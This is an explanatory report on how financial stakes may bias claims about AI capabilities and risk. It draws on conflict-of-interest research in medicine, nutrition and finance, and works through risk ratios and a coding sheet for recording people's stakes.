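# Measuring how financial interests shape claims about AI capabilities and risk

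## What a financial interest is, and what it would mean for it to bias a claim

Financial bias in claims about artificial intelligence (AI) is people's tendency to describe what AI can do, or how dangerous it is, in ways that benefit them financially. Whether this tendency exists, which direction it takes and how large it is are empirical questions. They matter because many of the statements that investors, governments and the public rely on come from people with money at stake, including executives who describe their own products, grant-funded researchers who estimate dangers, and critics who sell books. Researchers have measured this kind of bias in medicine, economics and finance for decades, but the work on AI is much newer.

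Suspicion of such bias became public in 2026. Within the same two weeks in early summer, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both published warnings that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control it and filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Anthropic's shares have traded since November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. In September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of catastrophe by 2030 as "doomsday narratives" and put the chance that the world would end by then at zero. He said the people spreading such fear must have "ulterior reasons", as quoted by Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for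 ulterior reasons’*.

Traders call this "talking your book", which means recommending whatever would raise the price of what you already own. The charge fits Huang as easily as the people he was criticising, since demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Both charges could be right whether or not extinction is likely.

### Stakes and conflicts of interest

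A stake is money that a speaker stands to gain or lose depending on what other people believe about AI. It may be salary, equity (shares, or rights to shares), grants, fees or investments. The link to belief is clearest with equity. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, and two days earlier the company had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. An employee with 100,000 shares could therefore sell 10,000 of them that day, and would receive $80,000 more at the top of that range than at the bottom. What buyers believed about AI that week helped to determine the price.

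In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined "conflict of interest" for doctors and researchers who deal with drug companies. The definition appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. A primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. A secondary interest is something else the professional may want, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. A conflict of interest is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

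On this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. A judge assigned to her sister's lawsuit has a conflict before the hearing opens, even if she would have ruled fairly. The National Academies committee notes that the term sometimes offends doctors and that some institutions write "relationships with industry" instead, which the committee thinks hides the risk without removing it. The committee singled out money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts more. What follows focuses on money for the same reason, so it can miss other interests. For example, a researcher who owns no shares may have spent twenty years defending a prediction about AI, and would lose a good deal if it failed.

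The definition needs some adjustment to fit an AI company. A medical researcher has to put financial gain second, but Anthropic's directors are supposed to weigh it alongside other interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. It explains in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust of "financially disinterested trustees" can choose most of the board, an attempt to place some control with people who have no financial stake. For judging claims, it is simplest to take the listener's point of view and treat an accurate picture of AI as the primary interest, whatever else the speaker may owe to shareholders.

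### Bias as a gap between two speakers

Three sorts of statement are at issue. A capability claim is about what a system can do now, a forecast is about what AI will do or cause by a given date, and a risk statement is about how likely or how serious harm is, denials of harm included. For any of them, bias is the gap between what a speaker says and what the same evidence would lead a comparable person without the stake to say:

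bias = (speaker's statement, given the evidence) − (statement of a comparable person without the stake, given the same evidence)

Suppose an employee with shares in the AI developer they work for gives a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2030, and a colleague with the same knowledge but no shares would have given 20%. The employee's bias is plus 10 percentage points. Bias is different from error, because if AI is doing most office work by 2030, the employee's forecast was more accurate than the colleague's even though owning shares biased it upward.

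Comparable people are hard to find, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the shares at the same moment, and people who differ in their stake usually differ in much else. Medical panels are an example. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a review that found 22 studies of how panel members' professions affected their judgements. Clinicians who performed a procedure tended to approve it for more kinds of patient. They may earn money from it, but they also know it best and presumably thought well of it when they took it up. In all five further comparisons, panels drawn from several disciplines were more cautious than panels drawn from one, but Eccles and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard to show which panels were right. Researchers can therefore start by comparing people with and without a stake,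 but they need further study designs to separate the effects of money, knowledge and prior belief.

The definition at least does not require knowing a speaker's motives. The National Academies consider it usually impossible to establish what motivated a particular decision, and add that even a small gift can influence people without their noticing. Comparing many speakers can show that financial stakes shift statements on average, without showing that any particular speaker was biased.

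### Four ways to be wrong, and who could gain

Inflation means saying more than the evidence supports, and dismissal means saying less. Either can happen with capability or with risk.

| Error | Example | Who could profit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability inflated | "It can replace your accountants", of a system that fails at half their tasks | Developers and their investors, through sales and share prices; chip makers, through orders; consultants who sell advice on adopting AI |
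| Capability dismissed | "It only repeats its training data", of a system that solves new problems | Rivals that are behind and want the gap to look small; authors critical of AI, through books and lectures; investors who have bet on a fall in prices |
| Risk inflated | "Disaster is certain within five years", on evidence that supports only a possibility | Safety organisations, through grants, and any of their donors who own shares in a developer known for caution; rivals that are behind, if alarm slows the leaders; consultants who sell audits; developers for whom danger advertises power |
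| Risk dismissed | "There is no danger", of a system that has already failed safety tests | Developers, chip makers and investors, for whom regulation or delay would be expensive |

These are possible motives, not evidence that anyone acted on them. Several groups appear in more than one row, developers most of all, because the same stake can favor opposite claims. Suppose a developer announces that its new system could help an amateur break into a bank's computers. The announcement helps sales by showing customers that the system is powerful. It also gives legislators reason to think the system may need rules, which would probably hurt sales unless they burdened smaller competitors more. Huang suggested another benefit, telling CBS that the companies issuing warnings are not seeking more laws and are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

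Anthropic's filings give some sense of how the balance can change with the audience. In the weeks around its confidential filing, the company published a warning about AI that builds its own successors. Its public prospectus followed in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a newsletter writer who takes the danger of extinction seriously, found that the company mentioned that danger only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal business as it could. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, instead emphasized the range of risks that Anthropic had set out for investors, including AI systems acting on their own. Both descriptions are plausible, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to name whatever might cost buyers money and a commercial reason not to dwell on it.

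Huang's emphasis changed too, while Nvidia's business stayed the same. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) compares the zero with Huang's advice only weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) reports that at a summit in Scotland in September, Huang called on the industry to put safety first and, in the same appearance, projected that chip sales would double. These statements are not strictly contradictory, since a company can lose control of a system without the world ending by 2030. But an unchanged financial stake cannot by itself explain the shift in his emphasis.

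This complicates a common tool for assessing testimony, the statement against interest (a claim that would cost the speaker money if others believed it). To apply the label to a developer's warning, an analyst first has to decide whether the warning harms the developer more through regulation than it helps through reputation. The analyst has to decide this before looking at what the developer said, because anyone who decides afterwards can make any statement look self-serving.

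### How money and opinion come to go together

Suppose a survey finds that people with a financial stake in AI are more optimistic about it than people without one. Money could have produced that pattern through selection, influence or suppression.

Selection means that money goes to people who already hold the view. An engineer who expects AI to transform the economy joins an AI company, while an equally able engineer who thinks AI is overrated joins a bank. Five years later the first owns shares and is enthusiastic about AI, but neither has changed their mind. The same happens when a foundation worried about extinction gives grants to researchers who were already worried. By the definition above, neither the engineer nor the researcher is biased, since each would have said the same without the money. The public may still hear some views more than others, because salaries and grants give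 the people who hold them more time and a larger audience.

A financial stake influences a person when it changes what they believe or say. For example, a consultant might write a cautious review of AI in January, accept shares from an AI developer in March, and write a glowing review in June without having seen any new evidence. The consultant may sincerely believe the June review.

Suppression can bias a claim even when every published statement is true. A developer might run ten safety tests and publish only the seven that its system passed. Only someone who knows about all ten can see the bias, so "the same evidence" in the definition has to mean all the evidence the speaker held, including what the speaker did not release. The National Academies list failure to publish findings promptly among the practices that conflict-of-interest policies are meant to prevent.

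These cases need different remedies. Taking away the consultant's shares might change the next review, but taking away the engineer's shares would not change the engineer's opinion. Addressing the three missing tests requires a rule about publication. To distinguish selection from influence, researchers need to follow people over time or find cases where people acquired a financial stake by chance.

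### Risk ratios and confidence intervals

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt of results or conclusions towards the interests of whoever paid for the work. Studies of it often report their findings as a risk ratio. For claims about AI, this is the share of favourable claims among people with a financial stake divided by the share among people without one. The term comes from epidemiology, where the "risk" is usually that of falling ill, and does not refer to danger from AI.

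A researcher might collect one statement each from 100 people with a stake and 100 people without, and judge 60 statements from the first group and 40 from the second to be favourable. The risk ratio is then 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, which means that people with a stake made favourable claims one and a half times as often. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that people with a stake made such claims less often. The ratio can mislead when favourable claims are common in both groups. If 80 of the 100 people without a stake had made favourable claims, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.25 even if everyone with a stake had done so too. The two shares are therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

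Another 200 people would have given a somewhat different ratio. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If the researcher repeated the whole study many times and calculated the range afresh each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true ratio. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is here

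√(1/60 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.147.

Dividing and multiplying 1.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.147) gives an interval from about 1.12 to 2.00. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the difference. With only 20 people in each group and the same shares (12 against 8), the interval would run from 0.79 to 2.86, which is compatible with no difference or a very large one.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not correct for selection bias or for a coder who was too quick to call statements favourable. It also assumes that observations are independent, but forty interviews with the same chief executive are not independent.

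### Why a conflicted claim can still be true

Who pays a speaker has no bearing on whether a system can write a working program. People accused of a conflict of interest are therefore logically right when they reply, as they often do, that others should judge their work and leave their finances out of it. The National Academies answer that, in practice, most people who depend on a professional's judgement cannot check it, that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close enough for trust in the person to decide them. A government deciding on rules for a model that its developer has not released is in much the same position.

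A financial stake changes how much a claim should move a listener. Suppose that when a system can do a task, an outside tester reports success 90% of the time and the developer 95%. When the system cannot do it, the tester still reports success 10% of the time and the developer 60%. A listener who starts at even odds should be 90% confident that the system can do the task if the tester reports success, and about 61% confident if the developer does. The developer's claim is much weaker evidence than the tester's, but it still counts slightly in the system's favour. If the developer instead reports failure, the listener's confidence should fall to about 11%, close to the 10% that the same report from the tester would justify. These percentages are invented. Real ones can come only from checking many claims, made by people with and without a stake, against what the systems turned out to do.

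## How medicine, nutrition and finance measured the effect of money on findings

Since the mid-1990s, hundreds of published studies have examined industry's influence on medical research, covering many thousands of clinical trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Medicine suits this work because most trial reports list their funders and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool. Economists have done similar studies of stock analysts and central bankers, whose claims are closer to forecasts.

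### The standard design

The design works like a medical trial in which studies are the patients and industry money is the treatment. The researcher checks whether studies with industry money reached more favourable findings than studies without it. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) applied this design to research on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk.

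The researchers first settled on a question, then collected everything published on it between 1999 and 2003. Their search returned 538 articles, of which 206 met their written criteria for inclusion. Without such criteria, a researcher can pick familiar examples and find whatever pattern they expect.

One investigator then recorded who funded each article, seeing only a list of its sponsors and the drink it concerned, not its methods or findings. The investigator also noted which finding would suit each sponsor, because a dairy organisation, for example, might gain from unfavourable findings about soft drinks.

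Two other investigators rated the conclusions as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. They read only abstracts and discussion sections, and the study's coordinator had removed the details of authors, journal and funding so that the investigators' opinions of the drinks industry would not bias the ratings. Each rated the articles alone, and the two then met to settle their differences.

Many articles named no sponsor or had mixed funding, so the comparison covered only 76 of the 206. Of these, 35 reported experiments. None of the 16 experiments funded solely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19, according to Katan's (2007) commentary, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* To test other explanations, Lesser and colleagues adjusted for the year, the drink and the authors' own ties to industry. They could not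 check whether industry had paid for better or worse studies, because the articles' methods differed too much.

Studies of drug research usually do make that check. Many also rate results and conclusions separately. The results are what the researchers measured, and the conclusions are what they say the measurements mean.

### A risk ratio worked by hand

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) covers 63 animal studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against clogged arteries. The conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of the 19 studies that industry had at least partly funded, and in 21 of the 28 that named only other sponsors.

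18/19 = 0.947

21/28 = 0.750

risk ratio = 0.947 / 0.750 ≈ 1.26

The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/18 − 1/19 + 1/21 − 1/28) ≈ 0.122, which gives a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.60, only just including 1. Because three quarters of the comparison group was favourable, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.33.

Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which is easy to confuse with a risk ratio. Odds are the number of favourable cases divided by the number of others. In these 47 studies, the odds are 18 to 1 with industry money and 21 to 7, or 3 to 1, without it, so the odds ratio is 6, while the risk ratio is 1.26. Lesser and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 7.61 (interval 1.27 to 45.73) for favourable against unfavourable conclusions. That looks far larger than the statin figure, but among the experiments they reviewed, 100% of those with industry money and 63% of those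 without it avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a risk ratio of about 1.6.

The statin studies also show why results need to be rated separately. Among the studies that reported numbers, results favoured the drug in 9 of 17 with industry money and 18 of 25 without it, a risk ratio of 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23). (The paper's text gives 9 of 19, but its table and risk ratio both match 17.) The sizes of the measured benefits differed more clearly. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations (a measure of how much animals vary) in studies without industry money, 0.73 in studies where industry was the only sponsor, and 0.67 in studies with mixed funding.

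Researchers with industry money thus measured smaller benefits but endorsed the drug more often. Someone who rated only their conclusions would have reported that industry money inflates claims about the drug, the opposite of what the measurements alone would suggest.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that both patterns could serve a drug company. A modest estimate in animals saves it from paying for human trials that fail, while a generous estimate in humans helps to get the drug approved. This may be right, but they had set out to test whether industry money went with larger effects. They offered the explanation after finding smaller ones, and almost any result can be made to look self-serving after the fact. The two groups of studies may also have differed in ways unrelated to money, such as the dose or the species.

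### What thousands of drug trials show

Forty-seven animal studies are too few to settle much, so reviewers pool many comparisons. The best-known of these reviews come from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues, 2012) combined 48 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (risk ratio 1.24, 1.14 to 1.35) and to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.31, 1.20 to 1.44). Some sources, including *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014), cite a figure of 1.32 (1.21 to 1.44) for this review, but that figure does not match the review's abstract.

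Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) updated the review under the same title, with 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. The ratios changed little, to 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) for results and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for conclusions. If half the trials without industry money reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean 67% of industry-funded trials did.

The estimate for side effects was much less stable. In 2012, industry-sponsored studies appeared 1.87 times as likely to report favourable findings on harm, with a narrow interval of 1.54 to 2.27. In the update, the ratio was 1.37, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93. Both estimates relied on only a handful of papers. They leave unsettled whether sponsors tilt findings about harm, which is the question that matters most for claims about risk.

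In the update, conclusions also agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Some of the bias therefore enters when authors interpret their results, and a careful reader can catch it by comparing the summary with the tables.

The bias in the results themselves is harder to explain. Lundh and colleagues checked whether industry trials were run less carefully, for example in how they assigned patients to treatments or kept track of those who dropped out. The only difference they found was that industry trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. They concluded that industry trials have a bias that the standard quality checks do not detect.

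Those checks assess whether researchers ran a trial properly, not whether the sponsor chose an easy comparison or left other trials unpublished. They also cannot rule out an innocent explanation, the one described earlier as selection rather than influence. A company that drops its weak drugs early and pays for large trials only of the promising ones will get more favourable results even if every report is scrupulous.

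*Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises the 2012 review's findings on trials that compared one company's drug with another's. Results were 4.64 times as likely to favour the drug under test when its own manufacturer paid for the trial as when the maker of the comparison drug did (2.08 to 10.32). For conclusions, the ratio was 5.90 (2.79 to 12.49). Both sponsors are drug companies with similar expertise, so a general difference between industry and university research cannot account for the gap. The ratios are larger than those for drug trials in general partly because the two sponsors want opposite answers. The gap could still reflect companies choosing to test their drugs only against rivals they expect to beat.

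The pattern is not equally strong everywhere. Probst and colleagues list 11 studies of surgical research, five of which found a statistically significant association between industry money and positive outcomes. In five of the other six, trials with industry money were still positive more often, for example 81% against 68%, and those five studies may have been too small to distinguish a modest difference from chance. In the remaining study, on head and neck surgery, independent trials were positive more often, by 51% to 35%. Nine of the 11 studies took their trials from a few journals or conferences rather than searching the whole literature, so these percentages may not hold for surgery in general.

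A high share of favourable findings means little without a comparison group. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials. Of the 409 with industry funding, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's treatment. Journals and readers prefer trials that succeed, so highly cited trials would probably lean positive whoever paid for them. It is more informative to compare the industry-funded trials with each other. The share was 92% where industry paid for everything and 80% where it shared the cost.

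### Guidelines, editorials and other advice

Most public claims about AI are more like expert advice than clinical trials, so the closest medical evidence comes from *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020). It reviewed 21 studies of texts whose authors interpret other people's research, including reports by committees that advise drug regulators, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarise a literature without searching it systematically.

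| Type of text | Texts pooled | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 7.1 |

The last column shows how many texts by conflicted authors someone would have to read, instead of texts by unconflicted authors, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

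The guideline data are compatible with conflicts of interest making favourable recommendations anywhere from 7% less common to 69% more common. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, emphasise the lower end of that range and call the extent of the influence uncertain. They are right that 86 guidelines do not prove an effect, but the data do not show that conflicts are harmless either. A ratio near 1.26, meaning 26% more common, fits the data best, and a true ratio of 1.5 would fit about as well as 1.06.

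The estimates for all four types of text point in the same direction, and the confidence interval for the combined estimate excludes 1. Nejstgaard and colleagues added the combined analysis after planning the others, so it deserves slightly less weight than a preplanned one.

Opinion pieces have the highest ratio. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that editorials leave more room for interpretation than guidelines, which often follow a standard method, or narrative reviews, which go through peer review. That explanation is plausible, and it is worrying for AI because so much of the public argument about it takes place in interviews and essays. The ratio is very uncertain, however, because the four studies behind it differed by much more than chance would explain, and the interval runs from slightly below 1 to more than 7.

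The smallest and most precise estimate comes from 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, where members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval as members without one (1.07 to 1.21). Members of the same committee hear the same evidence, so their votes come closer than editorials to the comparison that defines bias, although the pooled figure also combines votes on different products.

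Two weaknesses could bias these estimates in opposite directions. In 15 of the 21 studies, the texts dealt with different drugs or different patients, so conflicted authors may sometimes have been praising better drugs, which could make the ratios too high. In 11 studies, the researchers relied entirely on authors' disclosures. Any authors with undisclosed ties would have been counted in the comparison group, making it more similar to the conflicted group, which could make the ratios too low.

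Professional interests may also matter, but the evidence is limited. In one study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels with a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening (0.92 to 4.77). As with the medical panels described earlier, professional loyalty and income are hard to separate.

### Passive smoking and diet drinks

Literature reviews on a single question allow a cleaner comparison than trials of different drugs, because their authors have much the same evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared reviews published from 1980 to 1995. According to the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, there were 106 reviews, and authors with tobacco industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is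 not harmful.

The 88 is an odds ratio. A risk ratio that high would require almost none of the unaffiliated authors to have found passive smoking harmless. If, hypothetically, 90% of affiliated authors and 10% of unaffiliated authors had found it harmless, the odds ratio would be 81 and the risk ratio 9. The gap between the two groups is still enormous by the standards of drug research. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not allow for it.

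Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, found 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, while all four funded by competitors, mainly the sugar industry, reached unfavourable ones. Eight reviews is a small sample, but differences in expertise or study quality seem unlikely to explain the split.

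Their figures for the remaining 23 reviews depend heavily on the rating rules and are hard to interpret without them. Only one of the 23 had favourable results, yet 15 had favourable conclusions. The raters counted results as favourable only if they were positive for every group of people a review covered. They counted conclusions as favourable even when inconclusive, because an inconclusive verdict is consistent with there being no link between the drinks and weight gain. As a result, the risk ratio for the sweetener industry was 17.25 for results (2.34 to 127.29) and about 1.5 for conclusions.

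Mandrioli and colleagues checked authors' disclosures against declarations in other articles, public databases and CVs, and found that authors had failed to disclose financial conflicts in 13 of the 31 reviews. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 22 reviews whose authors had ties to the food industry, disclosed or not, and in 4 of the 9 whose authors had none.

### Stock analysts and central bankers

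A recommendation to buy a share can soon be checked against the share's market price, without the decades of dispute that may follow a conclusion about a drug. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) used share prices to test whether a financial stake distorts analysts' judgement or merely accompanies better information.

One finance study covered 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. An investment bank, called the underwriter, manages such a sale, and its analysts may later advise investors on the same shares. Those analysts have a stake, since their pay often depends partly on helping the bank win underwriting business. They may also know the company unusually well because they helped examine it before the sale.

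If underwriters' analysts know more than other analysts, investors should react more strongly to their advice and the shares they recommend should do better. If they are biased, investors should react less strongly and the shares should do worse.

In the first month that US rules allowed underwriters to comment on a company's newly issued shares, their analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations on those shares than other analysts did. Adjusted for company size, share prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended them and 4.4% when another analyst did. In the two years after the first sale, shares recommended by their underwriters returned over 50 percentage points less than shares recommended by other analysts. Investors evidently gave less weight to the underwriters' recommendations, but still trusted them too much.

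To test whether some banks simply employed worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of clients with its recommendations of non-clients. At 12 of 14 banks, the non-clients' shares did better. This comparison is much stronger than most in medicine because it holds the bank's general competence roughly constant, but it does not fully exclude selection. A company may choose a bank whose analysts already admire it, and those analysts could be sincerely too optimistic. The two-year figure also starts on the day the shares were first sold, so part of the gap existed before the analysts recommended them. Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which fits the suspicion that they were trying to prop up the price.

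Central bank economists have a different kind of stake because they evaluate their own employer's policy. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared their research with that of academics on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to lower interest rates and stimulate the economy. The sample was 54 papers on the United States, Britain and the euro area, according to Kempf and Pastor, two of the paper's authors.

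The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation, and their abstracts used more positive language. Unlike in the statin studies, the results and the language pointed in the same direction. Looking for a mechanism, Fabo and colleagues found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. A survey of central banks also showed that managers were substantially involved in producing research.

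The career finding is suggestive because it links the size of an economist's estimate to a personal reward. But banks may simply promote their best economists, and the best economists may have found the larger effects. Nobody knows the true effect of quantitative easing, so the comparison cannot show whether the central bankers overestimated it or the academics underestimated it. Michaely and Womack could use share prices to determine which group had been wrong.

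### What carries over to AI

Researchers can apply much of the procedure to AI with little change. They can rate statements without knowing who made them, look for undisclosed stakes, and decide in advance which answer would benefit each speaker. They can also separate results from conclusions. A developer's table of test scores is a result, while the claim in its announcement that the system "performs like an expert" is a conclusion. The medical evidence gives reason to expect that conclusions will not match results, and to look for the mismatch in the developer's summary.

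These risk ratios cannot be used to predict the ratio for claims about AI. The ratio of about 1.3 comes from drug and device studies, most of which had to follow rules on how to run a trial. Studies of opinion pieces, passive smoking and diet drinks produced ratios from about 1.5 to above 17, some of them so imprecise that they mean almost nothing.

Pooling studies is also much harder in AI than in medicine. Cochrane's reviewers could draw on thousands of trials because a drug stays the same for years while many teams test it. An AI developer may test a system once, around its release, and replace it within months. Outsiders who repeat the test may have a different version, different tools or less computing power, so financial interests are only one possible reason when their scores differ from the developer's.

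Unlike most of medicine, AI has a large supply of claims with dates attached. A forecast that AI will do most office work by 2030 will turn out right or wrong, as a share recommendation does, so researchers can measure error as well as disagreement. But the forecasts will provide less evidence than their number suggests, because hundreds of them may depend on the same few developments, whereas Michaely and Womack had data on 391 companies whose fortunes differed. If progress is fast, everyone with a stake in fast progress will look well calibrated, including those who would have predicted it regardless of the evidence.

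## Recording who has a stake in AI, and how large it is

Most medical trial reports disclose who funded the trial, but public claims about AI seldom come with a similar disclosure. A chief executive may tell an interviewer that AI will soon replace lawyers without listing her shares, and a campaigner may call the technology a fraud without naming his donors. Anyone who wants to compare such claims by the speaker's financial stake therefore has to compile a record of those stakes first.

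### Whom to include and which ties count

Researchers should choose the claims first, then list the people who made them. If a study covers forecasts that newspapers printed in 2026, the list should include everyone who made one, even professors and civil servants with no obvious connection to the industry. A researcher who starts with people known to have a financial interest has to find a comparison group separately, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to money. Whoever records the stakes should not see the claims, because seeing them could bias the record. Lesser and colleagues kept funding and conclusions separate for the same reason in their study of soft drinks.

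A useful list of ties already exists in *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for social scientists whose research uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It covers research funding, joint research, free computing power or model access, present and past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with a financial interest in such models. Authors should list these ties even if they think the ties didn't affect their work. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed entry. One author works for the bank NatWest, which had no role in the research, and another's grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid about $70 for access to models. The entry gives the payer and the amount, so readers can see how little money was involved.

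Book royalties, lecture fees, donations to campaigns and bets that AI shares will fall also count as stakes in the public argument about AI, including when they reward criticism of it. Google has applied this reasoning to its own critics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, because the group's funder, Oracle, stood to gain if Google suffered.

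With grants, the donor's own investments matter too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, runs on a $36 million grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' share listings. A researcher who relies on such donors could gain from alarm about AI, which may attract grants, and from optimism about AI companies' profits, which makes the donors richer. The record should include both interests. Many charities outside AI safety also now have some interest in Anthropic's share price, since the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

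There is no natural cutoff for how many years back to look. *Nature* asks authors about the previous three years, *PNAS* about four and *Science* about five (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). Five years seems a sensible default for income, because a researcher who has recorded the dates can repeat the analysis with a shorter window. Shares count for as long as the person holds them, regardless of when they acquired them. Money that a person expects to receive, such as a grant due for renewal, also counts.

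### The coding sheet

Each tie gets its own entry. The three people below are invented, and the same fields apply to all of them.

| Field | Engineer at an AI developer | Researcher at a safety nonprofit | Author of a book attacking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Salary and shares | Salary from grants | Royalties and lecture fees |
| Payer | The developer | The nonprofit, and behind it a foundation whose main donor owns AI shares | A publisher and several event organisers |
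| Size | All earned income, plus shares worth six years' salary | All earned income | About 40% of income |
| Dates | Since 2023; can sell shares from May 2027 | Since 2024; grant ends March 2027 | Since 2025; royalties continue |
| Claims it rewards | High capability; direction on risk unclear | High risk; through the donor, also high company profits | Low capability |
| Evidence | Staff page; value of shares estimated | Foundation's grant list | Book and event programmes; income estimated |

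The size of a stake needs to be recorded relative to income, because a $10,000 fee is 2% of a year's income for someone who earns $500,000 and 25% for someone who earns $40,000. For shares, it helps to record their total value in years of salary and the gain from a 10% rise in price, since claims about AI are more likely to move the price a little than to create or destroy the holding's entire value. None of the studies described below recorded amounts of money, so they cannot show whether people with larger stakes make more favourable claims. Medical researchers look for this kind of pattern because it is harder to attribute to other causes than a difference between two groups.

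The researcher has to fill in the row on rewarded claims before anyone reads the statements. The entry can be "unclear", and often will be for developers' statements about risk. It also helps to distinguish "no stake" from "unknown", because a professor whose website lists no grants may have none or may not list them.

### Where the information comes from and what each source misses

Author affiliations are the easiest data to collect, because a program can read them from thousands of papers. They identify employees but miss professors with company grants, former employees and anyone who owns shares. Funding statements in the acknowledgements reveal some of those grants, if authors remember to mention them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2025) found that authors seem to differ over whether past funding, special access to data and collaboration count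 as competing interests.

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, links each author to their other publications. A researcher can use it to find a company grant that someone acknowledged in a 2023 paper but left out of a 2025 one. It cannot reveal money that no paper mentions, and it can list papers under the wrong author when names are similar, so the researcher needs to check matches by hand.

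CVs can fill some of these gaps, including grants that produced no publication. But people choose what to put on their CVs, and few list their investments. Companies' lists of awards and fellowships don't depend on what recipients disclose, though they usually cover competitive programmes rather than private gifts or consulting contracts.

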